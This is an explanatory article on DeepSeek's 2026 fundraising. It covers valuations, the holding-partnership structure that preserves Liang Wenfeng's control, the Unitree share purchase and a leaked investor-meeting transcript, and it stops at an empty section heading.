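# DeepSeek's second funding round and its stake in Unitree, 2026

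## DeepSeek, Unitree and what was announced in August 2026

In the first week of August 2026, the Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek resumed a sale of new shares that it had paused in July. It sought about $8 billion at a valuation of about $74 billion, but investors had yet to sign. That week it also took shares worth 140.8 million yuan ($20.8 million) in the stock-market listing of Unitree Robotics, a maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, and warned developers that its prices would go up. When the share sale closed in the autumn, DeepSeek had reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (a little under $16 billion), about double its target.

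Some headlines made the funding round sound complete. The headline of Dina (2026) was *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker*, but further down the article described the company as "seeking" the money and said that the size, timing and investor list could still change. TechNode stated explicitly that the news concerned a reported discussion, not a completed round.

The news came out over three days. On 4 August the business magazine Caijing, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the talks had resumed with a goal of 50 billion yuan. *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026) relayed the report in English the next day. On 6 August Bloomberg, also citing unnamed people, put the figure at "close to $8 billion". The same day, DeepSeek issued a notice to developers, covered in TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans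 Significant API Price Increases* (2026), and Unitree announced who would get shares in its listing. Only the notice and the Unitree announcement came from the companies themselves. DeepSeek had still not disclosed how much it raised when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* appeared on 20 November.

### DeepSeek before its first outside investors

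DeepSeek develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was born in 1985, studied engineering at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and began his career applying machine learning to financial trading. With two classmates he founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and managed about $10 billion at the end of 2025. The fund built its first large computing cluster in 2019. By 2021 Liang was buying large quantities of Nvidia's graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. He reportedly obtained 10,000 A100s before the United States restricted chip sales to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research group to work on artificial general intelligence, separate from the fund's trading. That July it spun the group off as DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou.

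The hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. At first, venture capital firms had little interest in investing because they doubted that they could soon sell their shares at a profit. Later, DeepSeek itself turned investors away. Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) describes a "years-long strategy of rejecting outside funding". High-Flyer's backing also allowed DeepSeek to put off making money from its work, and in 2024 the company said that it was concentrating on research and had no immediate plans to commercialise it.

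DeepSeek differs from the large American laboratories in two ways. It publishes the weights of its models, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy, though it does not publish the training data. It also works hard to make its models cheap to run, partly because US export controls limited the chips it could buy. Publishing the weights lets other firms host the same models and undercut the access DeepSeek sells, but it also spread the models widely. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, DeepSeek's was the most-used open-weight family between November 2024 and November 2025.

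Most people outside the field first heard of DeepSeek in January 2025. On 20 January it released R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Within a week DeepSeek's phone app, released earlier that month, passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia's shares lost more than a sixth of their value as investors questioned whether good AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. DeepSeek did not use the attention to raise outside money. It kept releasing models through 2025, most under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use with almost no conditions.

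Australia's government ordered DeepSeek's products removed from its systems and devices, and the US defence budget law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove the company's AI from theirs, with narrow exceptions. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused DeepSeek of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data.

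DeepSeek's current model family, V4.1, replaced V4, which the company previewed in April 2026 and released in full in two steps, on 31 July and 13 August. The funding news came between those two releases. The first V4.1 model, V4.1-Flash, came out on 10 September. It has 552 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 8 billion at a time to process text and 16 billion to generate it, according to the launch notice (DeepSeek, 2026). This is the main reason it costs little to run. The notice also announced lower prices and the retirement of the larger V4-Pro, whose users would get V4.1-Flash until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that the weights are free to download under the MIT licence. The newest entry in DeepSeek's release list for developers (DeepSeek, 2026) is an update to V4.1-Flash dated 17 October, and the list does not include a V4.1-Pro.

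### Unitree before its listing

Unitree is also from Hangzhou, and the Chinese press groups the two companies with four other local start-ups as the city's "Six Little Dragons". DeepSeek relied on its parent company for funding, while Unitree had raised more than a billion yuan in nine funding rounds by 2025.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, built an electric four-legged robot called X Dog in 2015 as a graduate student at Shanghai University. He joined the drone maker DJI after graduating in 2016, but left to start Unitree after the robot caught investors' attention that August. He started the company with a few tens of thousands of yuan of his own and 2 million yuan from an early backer. This account and the figures that follow come from 金融界's *DeepSeek、腾讯背后“撑腰”，宇树科技上市拉开具身智能资本序幕* (2026), a Chinese financial news article that draws on Unitree's listing documents. Wang is both chief executive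 and chief technology officer. Before the listing he held about a third of the shares, directly and through an employee shareholding vehicle, and controlled 68.78% of the votes.

About half of Unitree's revenue comes from humanoid robots and about 40% from four-legged ones. Most of its robots go to research, education and consumers, and a small share go to industrial uses such as inspection and firefighting. In 2025 the company shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, 32.4% of the world total and more than any other maker. Its Chinese rival AgiBot shipped over 4,000, UBTech shipped about 600 of its Walker model, and Tesla delivered 150 of its Optimus robots. These are still small numbers for a manufacturer, and the mix of buyers suggests that most of the machines are used for experiments or bought as curiosities, and that few yet do the work of a person.

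The accounts show very fast growth from a low base:

| Year | Revenue (million yuan) | Research and development (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 159 | 50 | −11 |
| 2024 | 393 | 70 | 95 |
| 2025 | 1,699 | 145 | 278 |

Unitree's revenue in 2025 was 1.7 billion yuan (about $250 million), more than ten times its 2023 revenue, while its research spending nearly tripled over the same period. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the robots, was around 60%, compared with an average of 40% at similar companies. Over 40% of sales came from abroad, where margins were about 15 percentage points higher than in China. The five largest customers together accounted for only 12% of sales.

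Unitree's profit weakened just before its listing. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose 68% from a year earlier to 423 million yuan, but profit excluding one-off items fell by more than half to 40 million yuan because the company spent more on research and sales. For the first half, Unitree forecast that revenue would grow 36% to 45% and that the same profit measure would fall 6% to 22%. DeepSeek was therefore buying into a company that was profitable, which is rare among makers of humanoid robots, but whose costs were growing faster than its sales.

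### Valuations and how investors hold their shares

A private company has no market price. When it sells new shares, it and the investors agree on what the whole company is worth before their money arrives, and this figure is the pre-money valuation. Suppose the founders own 90 shares and the two sides agree on a pre-money valuation of 90. Each share is then worth 1. Investors put in 10, and the company issues 10 new shares to them. The company now has its old business, worth 90, plus 10 in cash, which gives a post-money valuation of 100. The investors own 10 of the 100 shares, or 10%. In general:

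investors' share = new money ÷ (pre-money valuation + new money)

The founders' share has fallen from 100% to 90%, but it is still worth 90 on paper because they sold nothing and the cash went into the company. If 90 had been the post-money valuation, the same 10 would have bought 11.1%. The gap widens as the sum raised grows, so it matters which valuation a news story gives, and many don't make that clear. For DeepSeek's 500 billion yuan, both Zhang and TechNode specify the value before the new money. On those terms, the 50 billion yuan in Caijing's report would have bought 50 ÷ 550, or about 9% of the company. Doubling the money at nearly the same pre-money valuation, as happened by the autumn, nearly doubles the share that the founder and earlier investors give up.

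Either valuation is also extrapolated from the price investors pay for part of the company, and nobody has offered 500 billion yuan for all of DeepSeek.

Most of DeepSeek's outside investors do not appear in its list of shareholders because they invested through a limited partnership (the "holding partnership"), which holds the shares for them. A limited partner contributes money, can lose no more than it put in, and does not manage the partnership. The general partner makes the decisions, votes the shares, and is liable for the partnership's debts. An investor that supplies a tenth of the money in a partnership holding 17% of a company therefore has a claim on 1.7% of the company's value but no direct vote. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports, based on business-register data, that Liang owns 99% of the company that acts as general partner of DeepSeek's holding partnership. Selling shares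 this way reduced his economic interest but left him with nearly all of his control.

The register is the best public evidence on DeepSeek's ownership. It shows how much of the company changed hands, but not the price. Every Chinese company records a registered capital, a nominal sum that its shareholders have undertaken to pay in, divided among them according to their holdings. DeepSeek's rose in November from about 16.5 million yuan to 19.9 million, though investors valued the company at hundreds of billions. The increase of roughly 3.5 million is about 17% of the new total, close to the 17.3% stake that Yicai Global gives for the partnership of new investors. If the reported total of 105.5 billion yuan is right, investors paid around 30,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital.

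Unitree was headed for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. (According to 刘, DeepSeek is rumored to be aiming for the same board.) A company listing in China can reserve part of its offering for chosen investors before the general sale. In return, these investors agree not to sell their shares for a set period, called a lock-up. Unitree reserved 20% of its offering for such a strategic placement, and DeepSeek bought its shares from that portion.

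A lock-up is a serious constraint on the STAR Market, where new shares had risen by more than 400% on average on their first day of trading in 2026, as 金融界 noted before Unitree's debut. After a 400% rise, an ordinary buyer who got shares at 100 could sell them the same day at 500, but a strategic investor can't sell until the lock-up ends, whatever happens to the price. Most strategic investors in Unitree's placement accepted lock-ups of 12 or 24 months, while DeepSeek and the internet company Tencent accepted 36.

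Most of the sums in this story are in yuan. Dollar conversions use a rate of 6.75 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by DealStreetAsia's *DeepSeek resumes funding round seeking $74b valuation*, where 500 billion yuan equals $74.09 billion. Sources' own dollar figures are unchanged and can differ by a percent or so, since the yuan had strengthened slightly by November. The August reports differ slightly at this rate. Caijing's 50 billion yuan is $7.4 billion, while Bloomberg's "close to $8 billion" is about 54 billion yuan. Neither figure was final because the terms were still under negotiation.

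## April to June 2026: DeepSeek's first outside funding round

Reports that DeepSeek wanted outside money first appeared in mid-April 2026. The Decoder gives the April figures as at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, or about 3% of the company. The reported valuation reached $20 billion within three weeks and had risen again by 6 May, according to Fortune (2026). By mid-June it was above $50 billion, and DeepSeek had raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), some 25 times the April minimum. *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) calls this the biggest first-time raise by a Chinese start-up.

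These valuations came from unnamed people, and DeepSeek did not explain the fivefold rise. Competition among investors probably accounts for much of it. TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) describes many investors eager to take part. Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026) follows earlier stories in the Taiwanese newspaper DIGITIMES, which reported on 23 April that Tencent and Alibaba were interested in a $20 billion deal. Alibaba is not among the reported investors. DeepSeek had also never sold shares to outsiders, so there was no earlier price to compare, and the $10 billion may have been little more than an opening bid.

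Press reports give two reasons why Liang stopped refusing outside money. The Information (2026) traces the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in software. In Dina's retelling, Liang saw the preview of Mythos in April and concluded that matching such models would take far more data and computing power. The other reason is the need to keep staff. DeepSeek's employees held options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, but without an outside valuation nobody could tell what the options were worth. Rivals were offering high pay and their own options. 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) names three core researchers who left for Xiaomi, ByteDance and Tencent.

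The need to price the options fits the April terms better than the need for computing power does. A leading laboratory cannot buy much computing power with $300 million, but a sale of any size sets a price for the options. The need for computing power may explain why the round then grew so large.

### Who paid what

Sources differ on when the round closed. According to 金融界, the Financial Times put it at the end of May, while The Information reported 15 June. The new shareholders entered the company register only in mid-July.

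Liang himself was the largest contributor to the round, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, put in about 2% of the total. Early speculation had been that a different state fund, the chip investor China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, would lead the round.

The payments in the table below are press figures, all of which are listed by 金融界. The shares of the holding partnership come from the register, as reported in 财联社's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). The last column is those shares multiplied by the partnership's 8.52% stake in DeepSeek.

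| Investor | Reported payment (billion yuan) | Share of the holding partnership | Stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | about 20 | none listed | no new shares in the register |
| Tencent (internet) | about 10 | over 33% | about 2.8% |
| CATL (batteries) and the linked Puquan Capital | about 5 | about 16.7% | about 1.4% |
| NetEase (games) | about 3 | about 10% | about 0.85% |
| JD.com (online retail) | about 3 | about 10% | about 0.85% |
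| IDG Capital (investment firm) | about 3 | about 10% | about 0.85% |
| Monolith (investment firm) | about 3 | 9.7% | 0.83% |
| Shixiang (investment firm) | about 1.5 | about 5% | about 0.43% |
| Zhengxingu Capital (investment firm) | about 1.5 | about 5% | about 0.43% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | about 0.98 | invested directly | 0.28% |

The reported payments match the investors' stakes in the partnership. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion of the roughly 30 billion yuan in the partnership and holds a third of it. A company filing also shows that Monolith's fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for its 9.7%, which values the whole partnership at 29.9 billion. Adding the state fund brings the outside money to about 30.9 billion yuan. The figures for the outside investors are therefore fairly reliable, even though the press got them from unnamed people, but there is no similar evidence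 for Liang's 20 billion yuan.

Some investors took part indirectly, through the funds. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) identifies five state-backed partners in Monolith's fund, from Zhejiang province, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou. Their stakes in the fund come to about 610 million yuan. Andon Health, a listed maker of medical devices, invested 750 million yuan through Shixiang, about half of what Shixiang reportedly invested. According to TMTPost, Liang's team insisted on verifying the investors behind every participating fund so that shares would not end up with unknown parties.

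### How Liang kept the votes

For example, Korrun, a listed Chinese luggage maker, invested 40 million yuan in DeepSeek through a subsidiary, which bought a share of Monolith's fund. The fund put all its money into Hangzhou Chengli, the holding partnership set up in mid-May. The partnership then bought new shares in DeepSeek. Korrun indirectly holds 0.0114% of DeepSeek, but the shareholder in DeepSeek's register is Hangzhou Chengli.

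Liang casts the partnership's votes through its general partner, his company Hangzhou Chengce. The outside investors have no vote, but they get a claim on the value of the shares, access to nonpublic financial information, and priority in later funding rounds.

The information right has some value because DeepSeek publishes no accounts. 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026) notes that Korrun left DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit out of its filing, calling them commercial secrets. The priority right proved useful within months, when four of the investment firms bought again in the second round. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) confirms that the second round also used a partnership run by Hangzhou Chengce.

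When DeepSeek bought into Unitree, it had to state who controlled it. According to that statement, Liang held 31.0078% of DeepSeek directly and controlled another 68.7129% through two partnerships, Hangzhou Chengli and the older Ningbo Cheng'en, for a total of 99.7207%.

The remaining 0.2793% belongs to the National AI Industry Investment Fund, the only outside investor that bought shares in DeepSeek itself. The fund has a vote and, by most accounts, no lock-up. Its vote can't change any decision while Liang controls the rest, so its special terms may have more to do with the rules for state investors than with influence. 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that at least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own requirements barred it from entering such a structure. Those requirements can't apply to all state investors, since the five state-backed investors in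 Monolith's fund evidently didn't face them.

The lock-up is less well supported than the rest of the structure. TMTPost and The Decoder, following foreign press reports, say it lasts five years, and Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* takes the same figure from the Wall Street Journal. SiliconANGLE's *China’s DeepSeek reportedly raises $7.4B in funding at $50B+ valuation* (2026) notes that The Information and the Journal each cited sources, though these could be the same people. Accounts also differ on who is subject to the lock-up. 杨 (2026), in *消息称DeepSeek已完成其首轮外部融资，筹集超500亿元*, says it applies to all investors, while TMTPost and EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* say the state fund is exempt. The exemption is more plausible, because a lock-up of this kind would normally be a term of the partnership and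 the state fund is not a partner.

Company filings offer only indirect support for the five-year period. *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (第一财经, 2026) reports that Andon Health's filing warned shareholders of a long wait for returns and a risk that the company could not exit its investment in time, but the article gives no specific period. If the five years began in June 2026, they would end in mid-2031. TMTPost and 杨 do not say whether a stock-market listing would shorten the period, a question that became important once DeepSeek began preparing to list.

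### What the company was worth

Press reports in June put the valuation between 330 and 400 billion yuan. EMSNow reported "above CNY 330 billion", which looks like a conversion of the "more than $50 billion" in the English-language press. A source told Jiang the post-money valuation was about 400 billion yuan, and 金融界 reported "nearly 400 billion". Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, cites a Reuters range of $52 billion to $59 billion, which covers both 350 and 400 billion yuan. Some of the confusion comes from a 15 June entry in Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese companies. On 16 July 每日经济新闻, in *DeepSeek估值已“揭秘”* (2026), reported that the entry valued DeepSeek at close to 400 billion yuan, but four days later 第一财经 reported the entry's figure as around 330 billion.

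Better evidence of DeepSeek's valuation came on 16 July, when Korrun, Andon Health and the supplements maker By-Health all disclosed indirect investments in the company. Dividing the amount each paid by the stake it received gives a value for the whole company. The three filings seem to disagree, as 上海证券报 pointed out in *DeepSeek估值到底多少？三只A股公告数据“打架”* (2026), because the companies rounded their stakes to different numbers of decimal places. The last column below shows the range of valuations consistent with each rounded stake.

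| Investment | Paid (million yuan) | Stake in DeepSeek | Implied valuation (billion yuan) | Range after rounding (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolith's fund, in Korrun's filing | 2,900 | 0.8265% | 350.9 | 350.9 |
| Andon Health | 750 | 0.21% | 357.1 | 349–366 |
| By-Health | 130 | 0.04% | 325.0 | 289–371 |

A valuation of 350.9 billion yuan fits all three. Rounding is enough to explain the gap, though one commentator quoted in 上海证券报 suggested that investors had bought in batches on different terms. By-Health's figure of 325 billion is the least reliable because its 0.04% stake is the least precise, although 每日经济新闻 preferred that figure as more accurate in its report of 16 July. The state fund's purchase of 0.2793% for about 980 million yuan also implies a valuation of about 351 billion.

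DeepSeek's post-money valuation of 350.9 billion yuan equals $52 billion. China Money Network (2026) gives the same figure, citing filings by two Chinese investors. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) bases its figure on Korrun's filing alone.

The register allows a separate calculation, with a surprising result. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to 16,447,496 yuan. The new part is 8.80% of the new total, which matches the stakes of the holding partnership and the state fund combined. If all 51 billion yuan had paid for that 8.80%, the company would have been worth

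51 ÷ 0.0880 = about 580 billion yuan,

far above any reported figure. Counting only the outsiders' money gives

30.9 ÷ 0.0880 = about 351 billion yuan,

in line with the filings. Liang's 20 billion, in other words, bought no shares that appear in the register. The existing stakes support this. Liang's direct holding fell from 34% to 31.01% and that of Ningbo Cheng'en from 66% to 60.19%, exactly as they would if neither received any of the new shares.

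Liang may have paid in his 20 billion yuan without taking shares for it, lent it to the company, or not yet paid it when the register changed. The first possibility fits the numbers. At the price the outside investors paid, the existing shares were worth 320 billion yuan, which could be an agreed pre-money valuation of 300 billion plus Liang's 20 billion. The outside investors' 31 billion would then bring the total to 351 billion. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no source reports such terms.

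Liang kept control because he already had nearly all the shares and the outside investors gave up their votes. Jiang and Dina both credit his contribution to the round, but the register does not support this, since his stake shrank.

### For and against founder control

Liang's case for keeping control is based on DeepSeek's research goals. According to one of Jiang's sources, he told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. TMTPost reports that he also promised to keep releasing open models and to put research breakthroughs ahead of profit. Shareholders with votes might well object to both, because open weights help DeepSeek's competitors and basic research may take years to make money, if it ever does.

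Some investors also have interests that conflict with DeepSeek's. Tencent, which supplied about a third of the outside money, offers DeepSeek's models in its Yuanbao app and hired one of the researchers who left. Giving Tencent a say in DeepSeek's prices or research plans would have been risky. Liang also didn't mislead the investors about the terms, since he set out his priorities before they committed their money.

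The argument against investing is that unhappy shareholders can normally vote against management or sell, but these investors can do neither if the reported lock-up is real. If Liang backs the wrong line of research or charges too little for the models, they can argue with him but can't overrule him. One Chinese investor who took part in the talks considered DeepSeek's abilities among the best in the world but declined to invest, telling 第一财经 that the company had disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors would eventually exit.

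When one person controls a company, it also depends on that person's reactions. In July, DeepSeek suspended its second round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors, according to Fortune (2026).

Even with ordinary shares, the outside investors would have had little voting power, because they bought only 8.8% of DeepSeek and its founder, Liang, would still have held more than 91% of the votes. Venture investors with small stakes usually protect themselves by contract, with a board seat or a veto over major decisions, but the reported terms include no such protection. The partnership structure makes more difference over several rounds, because Liang can keep selling shares without giving up the votes attached to them.

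The reported terms also do not commit Liang to the policies that justify his control. He could stop publishing DeepSeek's weights or pursue quick profits, and the investors would have as little power to prevent this as to demand it. Their main safeguard is that much of his fortune depends on DeepSeek's value, but it is weaker than usual because he has told them that profit is not his first concern.

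## July and August 2026: the second round opens, stops and reopens

DeepSeek went back to investors about a month after closing its first round. The Financial Times reported this first. On 14 July Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan (about $71 billion). *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) added that the amount raised could be several times higher, depending on how many investors signed up, and that The Information had already reported a target of about $7.4 billion.

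At a valuation of 480 billion yuan, 10 billion yuan would have bought 2% of DeepSeek, a small addition to the money raised in June. The Information's figure of $7.4 billion (50 billion yuan) would have bought more than 9% and matched the first round in size. Two days after Bloomberg's report, Korrun's filing showed that outsiders in the first round had bought at a valuation of 351 billion yuan, so anyone joining the second round would pay at least 37% more per share.

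### The leaked transcript

On the evening of 22 July, a 42-page PDF transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors began to spread on the Chinese internet. According to its cover note, as described in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋* (姚, 2026), the recording was a file named "deepseek 0520.m4a" that dated from 20 May and ran for 3 hours and 44 minutes. Somebody transcribed it with speech-recognition software and had an AI model tidy the result on 16 July, two days after Bloomberg's story on the second round. The transcript does not separate the speakers and, according to the note, may get names and numbers wrong.

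In May, Liang was talking to investors in the first round, so "the money" in the transcript means the 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek was then raising, and the chip counts date from the spring. Some coverage blurred the date, including 林 (2026), *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, which places the meeting in the weeks of the second round.

Those counts attracted the most attention. In the Chinese text published by Gelonghui, an investment website, Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, presumably meaning Nvidia's H series. He said most had arrived in the previous month or two and large batches, "basically all Nvidia", would follow over the next few months. He wanted to spend all the new money on chips, even at a premium, because cash in the bank earned about 2% while a server paid for itself in ten months. But supply was the obstacle, and he said DeepSeek's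 purchasing department would have done extremely well if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026.

Liang blames the gap with the United States almost entirely on computing power. By his estimate, the largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese models use tens of billions. Training a model that big would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series, not counting research, and DeepSeek could not afford it even with all 50 billion yuan. According to a digest of the document, 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the Americans and has a twentieth of their computing power.

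He is more hopeful about Chinese chips, up to a point. He says four Huawei 950s do the work of one GB300 and come out two years later. He no longer sees software as the barrier, because programs written in a higher-level language called TileLang could move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. He expects proof of this within a year. But Huawei can't make enough chips. It had set aside about 16,000 for DeepSeek, compared with more than 100,000 for a large internet company. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked minutes, highlights a more sensitive remark, that the internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips".

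Much of the rest expands on Liang's known priorities, research and open models. He treats the chatbot and the developer service as by-products of the research. He describes keeping the team together as the company's one core interest, and says the first round reduced the risk of losing people by making employees' options worth a good deal. On his roadmap, models must first learn continually, then help to build their own successors, and only then move into robots. For investors worried that the research might fail, he says in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of selected questions and answers, that sales of model access alone could support a listed company if technical progress stopped.

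### How far to trust the text

The best evidence for the transcript comes from 李 and 温 (2026), two reporters at a Chinese business daily. For *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, they obtained a copy and checked it with institutional investors in DeepSeek, whom they do not name. The investors confirmed that the meeting took place in May and that the content was genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' questions.

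Other evidence supports the same conclusion. On 22 May, two days after the date on the recording, Bloomberg Law, citing unnamed people, reported that DeepSeek's managers had told prospective investors they would put research ahead of short-term revenue, and that Liang had restated his commitment to open models in at least one meeting. 姚 cites this report, which came out two months before the PDF. A list of 52 remarks, elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), appeared late on 22 July and reported that remarks from the meeting had been circulating for a month. The Chinese state-owned outlet Yicai also took the transcript seriously enough to base a story on it on 23 July, and The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays that story.

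The profit figures also offer weak evidence that the leaked call is authentic. Liang says that recovering the cost of a server in ten months corresponds to about a sixfold profit. *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* (Beliūnas, 2026) calls this the "6x pricing rule". According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek published a profit margin of 545% on its R1 model in February 2025, meaning a profit of nearly five and a half times cost. The two figures are close, but a forger could have looked up the published one.

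姚 searched for the original audio and found no public copy. Gelonghui and The Low Down both warn that Liang had not confirmed the text. Bloomberg had not confirmed the text either when it reported on the pause.

The text also contains obvious mistakes. In The Low Down's version, an investor asks about a coding agent "catching up to the MILES/office level". The translators explain "MILES" as DeepSeek's own training software, but it makes little sense for DeepSeek to catch up to that. More likely, the transcription software mistranscribed the names of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Opus. Liang's reply would then mean that DeepSeek could be fairly sure of matching Opus, while matching Mythos was only a goal. That would fit The Information's account of why he sought outside money. The software may also have got numbers wrong, so the chip counts are best read as rough figures, though there is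 little doubt that the meeting took place or about the gist of what Liang said.

### The pause

On 25 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had put the second round on hold. According to China Money Network's summary of the story, *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026), the company had told some prospective investors by word of mouth that they would not be signing yet and that the deal might resume later. It was unclear whether every investor had heard, and negotiations were still going on. The stated cause was Liang's annoyance at the online reports of his remarks. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, attributes his annoyance to people sharing the remarks without his permission.

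Liang's annoyance is understandable, because the leak broke an explicit request. Before the questions began, the host had reminded the investors that Liang had given them sensitive information, and had asked them not to pass on figures such as the number of chips or share screen recordings. The investors at that meeting are the obvious suspects. If one of them leaked it, Liang had reason to tell the next group less. ChinaTalk similarly interprets the episode as a breach by somebody who did not fully trust Liang's plan.

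Liang's reported remarks were also awkward. The halt came days after the transcript had set off a wide discussion of China's reliance on American hardware and its lag behind American companies (Hsiao, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny*). The United States restricts sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, so a promise of large Nvidia deliveries raises the question of how DeepSeek gets them, and the reported remark about "noncompliant chips" makes that question more pressing. In China, DeepSeek had just taken money from a state fund, and its founder now appeared to prefer American chips to Chinese ones. Either government might have taken offence, but this is an inference. Bloomberg's account attributes the halt to Liang's displeasure and mentions no official pressure.

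The timing suggests that the release of the chip counts bothered him. Remarks from the meeting had been circulating since June, and DeepSeek still opened the second round. The round stopped only after the full text came out, including the chip counts, which were new to most people. His views on open models and restraint were already known, as he had expressed similar ones in interviews in 2023 and 2024.

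DeepSeek made no official statement about the transcript or the pause. On 26 July, an unnamed DeepSeek insider responded to a rumour that Liang had frozen the round, ordered a review of how the company shared information with investors, and perhaps halted preparations for a listing. The insider told Sina Tech, a Chinese news site, that this was "not credible" and that most outside reports were false or guesswork, but did not say which parts of the rumour were wrong. Within two weeks, Caijing and Bloomberg were both reporting that the talks had resumed, so some kind of pause is likely. Its cause is less certain because the evidence for it is what unnamed people said about Liang's mood.

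### The terms in August

Ten days after news of the pause, Caijing reported that the talks had resumed. Bloomberg reported the same on 6 August. Investors did not get a lower price after the pause. The reported valuation was at least 480 billion yuan before it and 500 billion yuan afterwards.

According to ChinaTechNews (2026), DeepSeek was seeking about 50 billion yuan from existing and new investors, and meant to settle the deal by the end of August with little public disclosure, which is unsurprising after July. Bloomberg named one investor in the talks, Monolith. Monolith's fund had already put 2.9 billion yuan into the first round. *DeepSeek made AI cheap. Now it is raising $8bn and buying robots* (Dina, 2026) introduces Monolith as an early backer of Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, which could give the impression that it was new to DeepSeek. Monolith's interest in August showed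 that an investor with access to DeepSeek's private figures was considering buying more at a much higher price, which is a better sign for the company than interest from a new investor.

More names came out at the end of the month. China Money Network (2026), summarising reports in the Wall Street Journal and the South China Morning Post, lists three existing investors as taking part: Monolith, Shixiang and the battery maker CATL. The prospective newcomers were:

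- CPE and Legend Capital, two investment firms
- Stony Creek Capital, a private equity firm that specialises in semiconductors
- funds connected to the Chinese chipmaker GigaDevice
- state investors from the city of Hefei

The potential new investors were still in discussions. The terms had not changed since Caijing's report, and the deal was still due to close before the end of August.

On the August terms, the post-money valuation would have been 550 billion yuan, or about $81 billion, and the new investors' share would have been 50 ÷ 550 = 9.1%. The table compares these terms with the other reported versions of the deal. Its last two columns are calculated from the first two.

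| Report | Sum sought (billion yuan) | Pre-money valuation (billion yuan) | Post-money valuation | New investors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg's minimum, July | 10 | 480 | 490 billion yuan ($73 billion) | 2.0% |
| The Information's target, at Bloomberg's July valuation | 50 | 480 | 530 billion yuan ($78.5 billion) | 9.4% |
| Caijing, 4 August | 50 | 500 | 550 billion yuan ($81 billion) | 9.1% |
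| Bloomberg, 6 August | about 54 | 500 | 554 billion yuan ($82 billion) | 9.7% |

This is why headlines about the same deal gave different numbers. Stories that put the sum at $7.4 billion had converted Caijing's 50 billion yuan, while those that said $8 billion followed Bloomberg, which may have been given a slightly larger target by its sources or may have rounded up. The $74 billion valuation leaves out the new money and the $81 billion valuation includes it, so a reader who saw the first figure and then the second might wrongly think that the price had gone up.

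Readers also can't tell from the sum alone which round a headline is about, because $7.4 billion is a common dollar figure for the first round too. ChinaTechNews uses it for June in the same article that describes the August deal.

### Why the price rose so soon after June

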